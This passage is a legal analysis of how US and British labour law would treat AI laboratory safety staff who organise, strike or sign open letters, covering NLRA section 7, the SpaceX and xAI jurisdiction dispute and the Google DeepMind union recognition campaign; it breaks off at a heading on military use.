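Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to form unions, to bargain, and to take part in other "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". Two evaluators who write to their manager about night shifts are acting in concert. A single evaluator is also acting in concert if she writes on behalf of her colleagues or tries to get them to join her, but usually not if she complains only about her own shifts.

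A company may not dismiss, demote or threaten an employee for protected activity, but the employee can't sue over it. She has six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), and the Board's general counsel decides whether to prosecute. No court can review a refusal to prosecute (Legal 500, *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey*, 2026). If the counsel prosecutes, an administrative judge hears the case, the Board's members decide any appeal, and a federal appeals court may have to enforce the result. An employee who wins gets her job back with lost pay, minus what she earned elsewhere.

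The Act does not cover independent contractors, supervisors or managerial employees. A supervisor is someone who uses independent judgment to exercise at least one of twelve powers over other employees, such as hiring, promoting, disciplining or assigning them, or directing them while being accountable for their results. *Oakwood Healthcare* (2006) added that a supervisor must spend a regular and substantial part of her working time on this, which has usually meant at least 10 to 15%. The company has to prove that someone is a supervisor. An evaluation lead who spends five hours of a 40-hour week deciding which colleague takes which project spends 12.5% of her time on assignment, so she could be found to be a supervisor or an employee. If she only tells people to rerun particular tests, she is probably still an employee.

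Managerial employees set or carry out company policy at their own discretion, whether or not anyone reports to them. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court put the university's professors in this group because they largely decided what it taught, how it graded and whom it admitted. The Court also noted that the Board had treated engineers who led project teams as ordinary employees, even though they planned the work and evaluated the team.

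The National Labor Relations Board does not seem to have decided whether researchers at a frontier developer are employees, supervisors or managerial employees. Someone who designs and runs experiments is almost certainly an employee, however well paid. A team lead whose reviews determine other people's bonuses is probably a supervisor. A senior scientist with no direct reports may be a managerial employee if she sits on the committee that approves releases and executives nearly always follow her recommendation.

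Safety staff who are given more authority can therefore lose legal protection. If a company can't release a model without an evaluator's signature, it could argue that this power makes her part of management. The argument would be weaker if she only compared results with fixed pass marks, because she would then have little discretion.

### When a safety demand concerns employment

The leading case on walkouts is *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962). Seven workers left a Baltimore machine shop on a bitterly cold January day after the furnace broke down. They had no union and had not presented a demand before leaving. The company dismissed them for walking out without permission. The Supreme Court held that the dismissals were illegal, whether or not leaving was a sensible response.

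Those workers were cold themselves, but the Board has been less willing to protect staff who act for other people's safety. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), it held that nurses who called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home had no protection, because they had acted for the residents. In *Five Star Transportation* (2007), school bus drivers wrote to a school committee to oppose a new contractor. The Board protected the drivers who wrote about their pay and conditions, but not those who wrote mainly about the children's safety. An evaluator who co-signs a letter is therefore more likely to be protected if it mentions her own workload.

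Employees may also appeal to people outside the company. *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) concerned a newsletter at a Texas paper plant that urged workers to oppose an anti-union provision in the state constitution and criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. The Supreme Court held that section 7 covered both, since employees often improve their conditions through legislatures and courts. It added that some causes would be too remote from employees' interests for section 7 to cover.

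Workers can also lose legal protection for a public appeal if it is disloyal to their employer. In *NLRB v. Local 1229* (1953), usually called *Jefferson Standard*, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a contract dispute, handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. A federal appeals court went further in *MikLin Enterprises v. NLRB* (2017). Sandwich-shop workers who wanted paid sick leave had put up posters suggesting that sick staff were making customers' food. The posters mentioned the dispute, but the court still allowed the company to dismiss six workers for disparaging its product. That ruling doesn't bind courts in California, but it is an uncomfortable precedent for researchers who want to tell the public that a model is unsafe.

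Under Section 502 of the Act, employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" at their workplace are not on strike, so a union's no-strike promise doesn't bind them. In *Gateway Coal v. United Mine Workers* (1974), the Supreme Court required objective evidence of the danger. Proving the danger can take many years. In 1981, workers walked out of a Tennessee plant that handled depleted uranium. The Board ruled for them in 1999, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in 2002.

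The danger must also be in the employees' workplace. A technician who refuses to enter a biology laboratory run by an unreliable AI agent might qualify, but an evaluator who fears that a model will help someone release a pathogen in another city would not.

#### Three demands

Suppose four evaluators at a San Francisco developer each work 60 hours a week and ask for three more colleagues. Section 7 very probably covers this demand because it is about workload. If the company refuses and they walk out for a day, *Washington Aluminum* protects them. They can also tell a newspaper about their hours, provided they explain the dispute and don't attack the company's product.

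A demand to stop work on a less monitorable model design is much harder to protect. One such design is the looped transformer, which runs its data through the same layers several times, so more of its reasoning happens in a form people can't read. Researchers who object because the design would endanger the public resemble the nurses in *Waters of Orchard Park*. They would have a better case if they objected that the design would double the time they spend checking each model, or that the company would blame them for failures they couldn't detect. A court might still treat these as side issues.

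The Pacing the Frontier letter of July 2026, which asked the US government for help with tools to slow AI development, has even less to do with the workplace. Fortune listed Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among its signatories. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, also names Mark Chen and OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain. These signatories are almost certainly managers, so section 7 wouldn't protect them whatever the letter was about. Junior signatories could cite *Eastex*, but they would have to connect a possible slowdown to their own jobs, for instance by arguing that it would delay the automation of research.

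The junior signatories were probably safe in practice, since their own executives had signed and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. Staff who signed a letter their executives opposed would be less safe. California separately forbids employers from punishing staff for political activity, which might help them.

### Recognition and the duty to bargain

Section 7 lets employees make a demand, but the company can ignore it. The company has to negotiate only if a majority of a defined group of workers has chosen a union. The usual route is a petition supported by at least 30% of the group, followed by a secret ballot in which the union needs a majority of the votes cast. A company can also recognise a union without a vote.

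Under the Board's 2023 *Cemex* decision, a company that receives a credible claim of majority support must either recognise the union or promptly ask for an election. If the company then breaks the law in a way that spoils the election, the Board can order it to bargain. The current general counsel, Crystal Carey, has asked the Board to restore the earlier rule, under which the union must seek the election itself, according to Jackson Lewis' *Top Five Labor Law Developments For September 2026* (2026).

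Once a company has recognised a union, it must negotiate in good faith over pay, hours and working conditions (the "mandatory subjects"), though it doesn't have to agree to anything. Either side may raise other subjects, but neither may insist on them to the point of deadlock, and workers who strike over them lose their legal protection.

*First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981) distinguished mandatory subjects of bargaining from decisions management can make alone. A cleaning company ended its contract with a Brooklyn nursing home after a fee dispute and dismissed its 35 workers there. The Supreme Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects on those workers, such as severance pay, but not over the decision to end the contract. The Court named product type and design among the decisions that usually belong to management alone. For decisions that directly eliminate jobs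 but are based on the profitability of the business, bargaining is required only if its benefit outweighs the burden on the company.

| A union's proposal | Must the company bargain? |
|---|---|
| No evaluator covers more than one release at a time | Yes, because it limits workload |
| At least eight evaluators work on every release | Probably, so far as the number determines workload |
| Safety research gets 5% of computing power | Probably not, because it allocates investment |
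| The company won't train less monitorable models | No, because it concerns product design |
| Researchers whose work AI takes over get a year's pay | Yes, because it concerns the effects of a decision |

Union recognition also has limits in practice. The Communications Workers of America accused Microsoft of laying off more than 400 unionised video game staff without negotiating first, according to Law360's *CWA Says Microsoft Gutted Game Unions Without Negotiating*.

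The strongest reason to seek a contract is that a court can enforce it. Most collective agreements send disputes to an arbitrator, who could rule on a missed staffing minimum within days if the agreement provided for it. A group without majority support can also sign a contract if the company is willing, and the Supreme Court has allowed federal courts to enforce such agreements since 1962.

### Strikes and replacement

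A company may not dismiss employees for a lawful strike over pay or conditions. Since *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), however, it may hire permanent replacements and keep them when the strike ends. The strikers remain employees, and under the NLRB's *Laidlaw* decision (1968), those who offer unconditionally to return are entitled to the next vacancies in equivalent jobs, unless they have found similar work elsewhere. If they struck over the employer's own unfair labour practices, such as the dismissal of an organiser, they get their jobs back at once, even if the company has to dismiss the replacements.

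A recall list could be valuable at a frontier developer, though it can be worthless at a shrinking company. Anthropic added roughly 200 people a month between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so a replaced researcher might not wait long for an equivalent post. She would have no salary during the strike, however, and might also stop earning shares, depending on the share plan.

To be legally protected, strikers have to stop work completely. An employee who keeps working for pay but refuses one task is taking part in what the Board calls a partial strike, and the company can dismiss her. Repeated short stoppages can also lose protection. Researchers who refuse a single project therefore have less protection than those who walk out altogether.

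### Alexander's case for organising

Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in November 2026 that safety-minded staff who stay at AI companies should organise. He doesn't expect them to seek formal recognition. He writes that two employees who put up a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union" would have the protection they need, and that they could call it a research council if "union" sounded too hostile. He reports that a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already supports interested employees and is looking into ways to do more. The Coalition doesn't appear to publish its membership, so it is hard to tell how many people it represents.

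Alexander thinks an organisation could make companies more careful about dismissals, press for figures on how they divide computing power, and hold them to promises such as giving independent evaluators the same access as employees. He thinks this could also help honest executives, because outsiders have little reason to believe a promise that nobody inside the company can enforce. He suggests starting with recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, because it threatens researchers' own jobs and the issue could attract colleagues who care little about safety. He wants researchers to act quickly, because automation could start to make them obsolete as early as 2027.

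Alexander is mostly right about the basic law. Two people are enough for concerted activity, automation is a good choice of first issue, and employees who strike over a purely public cause lose their protection from dismissal. He also concedes that "AI might destroy the world" doesn't count as a complaint about working conditions. But protection depends on what the group asks for and whether its members are employees under the Act, not simply on having a sign. If eight of the dozen top researchers he imagines run teams, the company may be free to dismiss those eight.

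A company can replace strikers, which may leave them without work for a while, but it cannot fire them after the strike on the grounds that their jobs are filled. They stay on the recall list. A proposal that staff refuse to build a looped transformer gets this wrong in a footnote. It also doesn't mention that researchers who turned down that project and carried on with others would be on a partial strike, which US labour law generally does not protect.

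The research council carries a different risk, because the Act forbids employers to run or fund an organisation that deals with them over working conditions. Staff may set up and pay for a council themselves, but it would probably be illegal if a chief executive, even a friendly one, gave it a budget and chose its members.

Alexander relies more on scarcity than on law. He argues that a company wouldn't dare to fire dozens of nearly irreplaceable researchers, and that the scandal would hurt it if it did. This may be true of dozens of star researchers acting together, but Google dismissed 50 protesters in 2024, SpaceX dismissed eight engineers in 2022 and OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026. A new organisation most needs the law when it starts, because it has few members then.

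### Agreements between staff of rival laboratories

Alexander proposes a pact between staff at rival companies. Suppose OpenAI's chief executive says the company must build a looped transformer before Anthropic does. OpenAI staff could call their counterparts at Anthropic and ask whether they would strike if Anthropic built one. If both groups refused to build it, neither company would need to fear that the other would build one first. Alexander argues that unions can make such deals with less antitrust scrutiny than companies would face.

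Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. The Clayton Act of 1914 exempts ordinary union activity, because workers who agree on a wage would otherwise be an illegal cartel. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court held that the exemption applies only if a union acts in its members' interest and does not combine with non-labour groups, such as employers.

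The pact would have trouble meeting either condition. Staff who want to protect the public from an unreadable model aren't clearly acting in their interest as workers. If executives at either company encouraged the calls, the staff would be combining with employers, and the deal would look like two companies using their employees to agree on a product. Alexander accepts that the example may be legally borderline, and that a tacit understanding between the two chief executives would make it harder to defend. He would still welcome such cases because he expects them to attract publicity, move slowly through the courts and lead to weak penalties.

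The penalties could be large. A company or customer that wins an antitrust case recovers three times its loss. If a pact delayed a product by a month and cost a business $20 million, the award would be $60 million. An informal group has no money to pay that, so a claimant might pursue individual members, although labour law limits their liability to acts they took part in or approved. The two developers might not want to sue if the pact suited them, but their customers or the Justice Department could.

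Unions have a safer way to reach a similar result. In *Meat Cutters v. Jewel Tea* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed an agreement that stopped Chicago shops from selling fresh meat in the evening, because it concerned the butchers' working hours. Staff at two developers could likewise each demand that no evaluator cover more than one release at a time. The rule would slow releases at both companies, but it is a genuine limit on workload. Each group would have to make the demand independently, because the Court held in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) that a union loses its antitrust exemption if it promises one employer to impose the same terms on that employer's rivals. Unions can also bargain jointly with several employers, but the exemption is then safest for mandatory subjects of bargaining.

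Secondary-boycott law also bars a union from striking against a neutral company to make it stop doing business with the employer the union has a dispute with. The rule doesn't apply if Anthropic's staff strike over what Anthropic builds, because their dispute is with their own employer. But engineers at a cloud company would probably break it by striking until the company stops renting servers to OpenAI. Informal groups aren't exempt, because the Act's definition of a labour organisation includes employee committees that deal with management.

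Two Supreme Court cases of 1982 show how this affects political strikes. Both arose when American dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo after the invasion of Afghanistan. In *Jacksonville Bulk Terminals v. Longshoremen*, the Court held that federal judges couldn't order them back to work merely because their motive was political. In *Longshoremen v. Allied International*, it held that the same boycott was illegal because it hurt American importers and shippers who had no part in the dispute, and that the union could owe damages. Staff who organise a boycott for AI safety could likewise be able to continue for a while but be liable for damages afterwards.

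### Who has organised, and why most have not

Unions are rare in American computing. About 10% of US employees, and just under 6% of those in the private sector, belonged to a union in 2024. Government surveys suggest the share is roughly 3 to 4% in computing and mathematical jobs. According to Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*, the two largest US tech-worker unions are a University of California group with about 2,100 members and the New York Times Tech Guild with just over 700.

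The Alphabet Workers Union, formed in 2021, is the closest existing model for the organisation Alexander wants. It accepts members from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, but has not won a company-wide vote, so Google has no general duty to bargain with it. Dan Freedman, a Google engineer and member, told Bansal that conversations about organising had doubled in a year. The union is asking for voluntary exit packages before any forced redundancies, an end to quotas in performance ratings, and protection for workers on visas. Freedman said that it could make more powerful demands once members' jobs were secure. The current demands are ordinary labour terms, so the law protects staff who campaign for them, but none would require the company to assign another evaluator to a release.

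Workers without a recognised union sometimes win a concession by acting together. More than 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against a programme that records how they use their computers to train AI. Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time, but kept the programme. When laid-off Oracle staff jointly asked for better severance, the company told them it would accept only individual letters, and those brought no result either. In Britain, Google DeepMind staff are seeking formal union recognition.

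Pay is the most obvious reason so few join. A Meta worker in London told Bansal that until recently most colleagues had thought high pay made up for some risk of layoff. Other staff trust their company's leaders or dislike an adversarial relationship. Alexander tries to answer these objections with his research council. Many staff own shares, so they would lose money if a strike delayed a product. Staff who can quickly move to a rival also have less need of a union.

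Safety staff have another reason to be cautious about unionising: a recognised union represents everyone in its bargaining unit, and most people at a frontier developer don't work on safety. In a unit of 1,000 researchers and engineers with 150 safety staff, the other 850 might prefer higher bonuses to a slower release. The safety staff could also no longer negotiate separately over their own conditions. An informal group avoids these problems, but it can't make the company bargain.

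### The SpaceX letter

In 2022, employees at Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, circulated an open letter that called his Twitter posts an embarrassment and a distraction and asked the company to distance itself from them. SpaceX dismissed four of the employees who wrote it the next day. Its personnel department then questioned other staff, and SpaceX dismissed four more who admitted helping, according to Santiago (2026), in *SpaceX loses bid to force fired workers’ harassment case into arbitration*. SpaceX maintains that the eight had broken company policies.

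The dates below come mainly from the National Mediation Board's *53 NMB No. 8* (2026) and from the law firm Proskauer.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2022 | The eight engineers file charges with the Labor Board |
| 3 January 2024 | The Board's staff issue a complaint and set a hearing for 5 March |
| 4 January 2024 | SpaceX sues the Board, arguing that its structure is unconstitutional |
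| August 2025 | A federal appeals court keeps the case on hold |
| 14 January 2026 | The National Mediation Board, which oversees labour relations at railways and airlines, claims SpaceX as an air carrier |
| 9 February 2026 | The Labor Board dismisses the case for lack of jurisdiction |

The case lasted almost 39 months without a hearing, so nobody decided whether section 7 protected the letter. SpaceX had argued in January 2024 that it fell under the Railway Labor Act, which covers railways and airlines. Jennifer Abruzzo, then the Labor Board's general counsel, rejected the argument. President Trump dismissed her in January 2025, and her successors asked the Mediation Board for its opinion. The engineers objected that SpaceX carries only customers it chooses. The Mediation Board answered that rockets pass through the same airspace as airliners, and that anyone can email the company to ask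 for a launch.

The constitutional dispute ended without a final ruling. *5th Circuit Tosses SpaceX Appeal in NLRB Suit After NMB Jurisdiction Decision* (Mealey's, 2026) reported in June that the appeals court had dismissed SpaceX's appeal because there was no longer a Labor Board case to stop.

The engineers are still suing SpaceX under California law for harassment and retaliation. On 10 November 2026, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled 2–1 that SpaceX can't force the suit into arbitration. The ruling came more than four years after the dismissals and decided only where the case can be heard. The engineers won because a 2021 federal law lets people who allege sexual harassment avoid arbitration. That exception wouldn't cover staff dismissed over a letter about AI safety, and an arbitration agreement could keep their state-law claims out of court.

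#### What the ruling means for xAI

The ruling matters to AI researchers because SpaceX has acquired xAI (Fox Business, *NLRB dismisses SpaceX case over fired engineers, signals no future enforcement action*). The Railway Labor Act protects the right to join a union, but it has no equivalent of section 7's broad protection for staff who act together without one. A union would also have to organise everyone in the same type of job across the carrier.

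Read literally, the Railway Labor Act covers anyone who works for an air carrier under its direction. But in a footnote, the National Mediation Board discusses a 1963 appeals court ruling that the Act didn't cover employees of the airline Pan Am who maintained a nuclear research station, because their work had nothing to do with air transport. The SpaceX engineers had not argued that their work was unrelated to transport, so the Board didn't have to decide the point. That argument looks strong for a researcher who trains xAI's chatbot, but it would be harder to make for an engineer who builds AI to guide rockets.

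Nobody seems to have ruled on xAI's staff yet, so they may well still have section 7 rights, but they could have trouble using them. The Los Angeles Times' *Labor board gives up oversight of SpaceX in victory for Musk* (2026) reported that the Labor Board had signalled it would avoid future cases against SpaceX, and a researcher can't bring the case without the general counsel. State law offers a route that doesn't go through the Board. A former xAI engineer in California has sued over a dismissal that he links to safety concerns he raised, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

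### The Labor Board and its rule on silence

The Labor Board regained a quorum in January 2026, after about a year without enough members to decide cases. Since 17 August it has had three Republican members and one Democrat, with one seat vacant. By tradition, it overturns precedents only with three votes, which the Republicans now have. A federal appeals court held in December 2025 that the President may remove members without cause, as Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026) explains. The Board needs three members to decide cases, so two dismissals would leave it unable to do so again.

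Carey has made clearing the backlog of cases her first priority, ahead of changing the law. Law360's *NLRB Closes Memphis Subregional Office* reported that the Board closed the office in October to save money and divided its work between New Orleans and Little Rock. Proskauer doesn't expect companies to get Board cases frozen in the near term outside Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, the states covered by the court that helped SpaceX. That helps staff in San Francisco, though a developer with a data centre in Texas might try to sue there.

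The current rule on confidentiality and non-disparagement is still *McLaren Macomb* (2023). A company breaks the law by offering an employee a severance agreement that broadly forbids her to criticise it or discuss her working conditions, even if she never signs. The 2024 version of OpenAI's exit agreement, with its lifetime ban on criticism, would have been easy to challenge under this rule. But the rule doesn't cover supervisors, and it protects only what section 7 protects, so a company could still forbid an evaluator to reveal a model's test results.

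Carey has asked the Board to overrule *McLaren Macomb* in a pending case, *Valley Radiology*, according to the National Law Review's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb*. The Board doesn't seem to have done so by December 2026, but it has enough votes to. *Stericycle* (2023) is at similar risk. It makes a workplace rule presumptively illegal if the rule would tend to discourage employees from using their section 7 rights. The Board has also made arbitration more private by upholding, in August 2026, a supermarket chain's arbitration policy that contained confidentiality terms, according to the National Law Review's *NLRB Republican Majority and Ralphs Grocery*.

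The Board has already changed one precedent. On 23 September 2026, in *Lion Elastomers*, it went back to a test that makes it easier to discipline staff for misconduct during protected activity. Suppose four evaluators send colleagues a letter about staffing, and one attaches a confidential test result. The letter is protected, but the company can dismiss her if it shows that it would have dismissed anyone who shared that result. That would be hard to show if it had let a manager do the same a month earlier.

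## The union recognition campaign at Google DeepMind in Britain

In Britain, a public body can require an employer to bargain with a union that enough of its staff support. Staff at Google DeepMind's London office are trying to use this procedure and hope to make DeepMind the first frontier AI laboratory in the world to unionise, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Their main demands concern military uses of AI, over which recognition would give them little legal power.

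### From petitions to a formal application

Google staff had tried petitions first, and one had worked. In 2018, after thousands of them objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google gave up the contract and published the weapons pledge that it dropped in February 2025. Later letters achieved less. In March 2026, almost 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. In April, more than 600 Google employees opposed Google's contract for classified Pentagon work, but the company went ahead with it.

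A Google spokeswoman, Jenn Crider, defended the contract in April, saying the company was proud to support national security alongside other AI and cloud companies, according to a summary of a WIRED report in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). She added that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Refusing the work might have hurt Google's business. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* notes that OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft had made comparable agreements, whereas Anthropic refused and the Pentagon ordered its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

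A DeepMind software developer in London told The National (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026) that leaders had ignored two petitions, each with hundreds of signatures, and given "non-answers" at staff meetings. In early May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that its members at DeepMind had voted by 98% to seek recognition. Only existing CWU members took part, though some headlines called it a vote to unionise, and the union doesn't seem to have published how many voted. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that there had been "no vote to unionize".

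The CWU and Unite, a large general union, then asked Google UK to recognise them jointly and gave it ten working days to answer. On 19 May, Google rejected voluntary recognition but agreed to continue discussions through Acas, the public conciliation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026).

These talks didn't produce an agreement. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had left the talks to personnel staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides recognition claims. That day the organisers emailed all DeepMind's UK staff, urging them to vote in a ballot that the organisers expected within months. On 1 December Steinhorn still described the ballot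 as upcoming, and no date seems to be public.

Tom Hewett, a DeepMind spokesperson, gave a different account of the talks, saying the company had acted in good faith throughout and had listened both to staff who wanted a union and to those who opposed one. The opponents don't seem to have spoken publicly, so it is hard to know how many there are or why they object. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched*, from an older campaign across Google's UK business, lists common questions that probably reflect some of their worries. Staff asked whether everyone in the same role would get the same pay, whether they would have to strike, and whether they could still take problems directly to their manager.

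That older campaign grew out of the 2023 layoffs and complaints about pay and disciplinary procedures. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records an application by the same two unions at Google UK, but Google UK still had no recognised union in May 2026. The DeepMind campaign covers far fewer people.

### How many people the union would represent

Most reports say the unions want to represent about 1,000 people, but Steinhorn gives 1,200. The most likely explanation is that 1,200 is everyone in the London office and 1,000 is the group named in the application. Bot Mutiny describes this group as staff in "product-focused roles", which would exclude some staff there. But both figures are round, and the CWU said "over 1,000", so they may be different estimates of the same group.

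If "product-focused" excludes research teams, some of the people who study the dangers of Google's models may be outside the group the union could negotiate for. The number will stay uncertain until Google and the unions agree on the group or the Committee decides it.

### How a British union can force recognition

The procedure applies to employers with at least 21 workers.

1. The union writes to the employer and names the bargaining unit, the group it wants to represent. The employer has ten working days to answer. If it is willing to talk, the two sides get another 20 working days.
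2. If they don't agree, the union can apply to the Committee, which checks that at least 10% of the unit have joined the union. Until April 2026, the union also had to show that most of the unit would probably favour recognition.
3. The two sides try to agree on the bargaining unit. Otherwise the Committee decides, mainly by asking whether the unit is compatible with effective management.
4. An independent person runs a secret ballot. The employer must give the union access to the workers, and neither side may bribe or threaten voters. The Committee can usually skip the ballot if more than half of the unit are already members.
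5. If the union wins, the two sides negotiate over how they will bargain. If they can't agree, the Committee imposes a method.

The Central Arbitration Committee accepted most applications in the year to March 2026, according to its *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026). The third step could be more difficult for the DeepMind unions because Google could argue that the bargaining unit should include more of its British workforce, where the unions may have less support. Three hundred votes could win a ballot of 1,000 people but would probably lose one of 7,000.

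The Employment Rights Act 2025 also made the ballot easier to win. A union used to need a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least 40% of the whole unit, but now it needs only the majority of votes cast. The table shows the effect if half of the unit votes.

| | Unit of 1,000 | Unit of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Members needed for the application | 100 | 120 |
| "Yes" votes needed under the old rule | 400 | 480 |
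| "Yes" votes needed now | 251 | 301 |

The organisers told Steinhorn that they hope more than half of the office will vote. They no longer need that turnout to win, but Google could more easily dismiss a narrow victory on a low turnout as the view of a minority. If the unions lose, they must wait three years before applying again for much the same bargaining unit.

If each stage took the maximum time normally allowed, the result would come around the end of February 2027, although the Committee can extend most of the deadlines.

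#### The new right of access

Since 30 October 2026, unions have also had a legal right to meet and recruit staff at work, in person or online. Employers that keep refusing access can be fined up to £500,000 (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). Three days after the right took effect, Google announced an agreement with Prospect, a union for specialists and technical staff. Prospect can now hold recruitment sessions in Google's offices, including its headquarters at King's Cross. Google told ITPro that it had signed to comply with the new law (*Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*).

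The agreement covers about 7,000 people but not DeepMind, where a separate arrangement is expected, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*, which relays a Guardian report. Access doesn't oblige Google to negotiate. Prospect would have to recruit enough members and then seek recognition, as the CWU and Unite are doing now.

### What Google would have to bargain over

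When the Committee imposes recognition, the employer only has to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays. DeepMind is relying on this limit. The two employees Steinhorn interviewed said management's legal argument is that staff can't bargain over which contracts or technologies they work on.

DeepMind is right about what the law can force it to discuss. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, from the older campaign, has the same limit and asks for bargaining only on "Pay, Hours & Holidays". But Google could legally sign a voluntary agreement that also covers ethics and safety, even after a ballot.

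Imposed bargaining in Britain covers only pay, hours and holidays, whereas a recognised union in the United States can insist on bargaining over working conditions in general. Under the British rules, a union could insist on negotiating the 48-hour weekly limit in the monitoring-desk clause described in the discussion of staffing. Google could probably refuse to discuss the clause's rule that nobody covers two posts at once, because that rule is about workload. The rule that cuts off the agents when a post is empty is even further from the subjects that imposed bargaining covers.

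A bargaining method that the Committee imposes normally has the force of a contract, and a court can order the employer to follow it. A manager who then ignored the union's pay claim could be in contempt of court. But the order would only require Google to meet the union and respond to its proposals, and the company could reject them every year.

Unite notes that an employer must also consult a recognised union on health and safety, redundancies and transfers of staff to another business. "Health and safety" means the safety of people at work, so it could cover exhausted night staff but not people harmed by a model. The union can also ask for information it needs to bargain. If it were negotiating over hours, it could ask how long DeepMind's evaluators work before a release.

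According to Bot Mutiny, the organisers hope that British staff at OpenAI and Anthropic will copy them. One of the DeepMind employees Steinhorn interviewed thought that people in the United States worry more about AI's threat to humanity than about military contracts. A British campaign over that threat would run into the same limit as one over military contracts, because neither is a matter of pay, hours or holidays. Tiredness among evaluators would be a better starting point, because it relates to their hours.

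### When a collective agreement is binding

British law presumes that a collective agreement is not a legally binding contract unless it is in writing and states that the parties intend it to be. Most agreements contain no such statement, and employers keep to them mainly because they want good relations with staff and fear a strike. If Google agreed to everything the unions want but the agreement lacked this statement, the unions couldn't sue if Google then signed a new military contract.

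The unions can get round this by insisting on the statement, so that they can go to court themselves, or by negotiating terms that become part of each employee's own contract, as the Tesco staff's pay supplement did. The second route works only if the employment contract adopts the collective agreement and the term is suitable for one person to enforce.

Minimum staffing levels can fail that second condition. In *Malone v British Airways* (2010), cabin crew tried to enforce the crew numbers in their union's agreement after the airline reduced them. The Court of Appeal held that the numbers were not part of any individual's contract, partly because a handful of crew could otherwise have stopped a flight. A London evaluator who tried to enforce a minimum team size would face the same argument, because she could hold up a release that hundreds of colleagues had worked on. A union would be safest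 making the staffing minimum binding between itself and the company, and writing the limits on hours into individual contracts.

### Would a research strike be lawful?

If Google refuses to discuss military work, staff can put pressure on it mainly by withholding their work. Some have suggested a "research strike", in which they would keep doing other work but nothing likely to improve core products such as Gemini, Google's main AI model. The developer who spoke to The National said staff would discuss such a strike if Google ignored the concerns they raised through the union.

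A research strike would work slowly, because customers wouldn't notice for months that Gemini had failed to improve. A walkout by the people who keep Gemini running might affect Google within hours. Sofia Liguori, the engineer who resigned over Google's military work, told Steinhorn that systems like Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance and that their makers can't withstand strikes, but she added that a strike was not close.

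British law gives more protection than American law to staff who refuse only some of their tasks. The Labor Board would probably call this a partial strike and let the company dismiss them. In Britain it is "action short of a strike", which unions can organise lawfully if they ballot their members and give the employer notice, even if the employer does not recognise them. However, the employer may refuse to pay anything for partial work. In *Wiluszynski v Tower Hamlets* (1989), a housing officer ignored enquiries from councillors for about five weeks but did nearly all his other work. The council had warned him that it would not accept partial work, and the Court of Appeal allowed it to withhold his whole salary for the period.

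The reason for the strike is a harder problem, because a union that calls on staff to break their contracts can be sued unless the action concerns a "trade dispute" between workers and their employer. The dispute must relate wholly or mainly to matters such as terms of employment, dismissals, discipline or the allocation of work. If it doesn't, Google could ask a court to stop the strike within days. The unions could owe damages, capped by law at £1 million for the largest unions, and the strikers would lose their special protection against dismissal.

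In the closest precedent, *BBC v Hearn* (1977), television technicians who opposed apartheid threatened to stop the FA Cup final from being broadcast to South Africa. The Court of Appeal granted an injunction because the technicians objected to where the broadcast would go and had no complaint about their own conditions. Lord Denning suggested, however, that there might have been a trade dispute if the BBC had refused a union request for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts.

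A strike to make Google end its Pentagon contract would closely resemble the technicians' original threat. A strike for an individual right to refuse military work would be closer to Lord Denning's alternative. *P v NASUWT* (2003) also supports the second kind of strike. Teachers had refused to teach a disruptive boy, and the House of Lords accepted that a dispute over what work they had to do concerned their terms of employment.

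But the House of Lords had warned in *Universe Tankships v ITWF* (1982) that a union can't create a trade dispute simply by asking an employer to put an unrelated demand into its staff's contracts. Parliament tightened the definition of a trade dispute the same year by adding the words "wholly or mainly". A judge would therefore look for the real purpose of a strike at DeepMind. Chadfield has publicly called on Google to stop "circling the ethical drain of military-industrial contracts", and an employee told Computer Weekly that Israel's use of Google's AI "must end immediately". Statements like these may help recruit colleagues, but Google's lawyers would quote them to argue that the dispute is mainly about foreign policy.

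Staff can therefore lawfully strike over more issues than the law requires Google to bargain over. For example, Google could refuse to bargain over a right to decline certain tasks, and the unions could then call a strike over the refusal, provided their main aim was to win that right.

### The four demands

#### Ending military use

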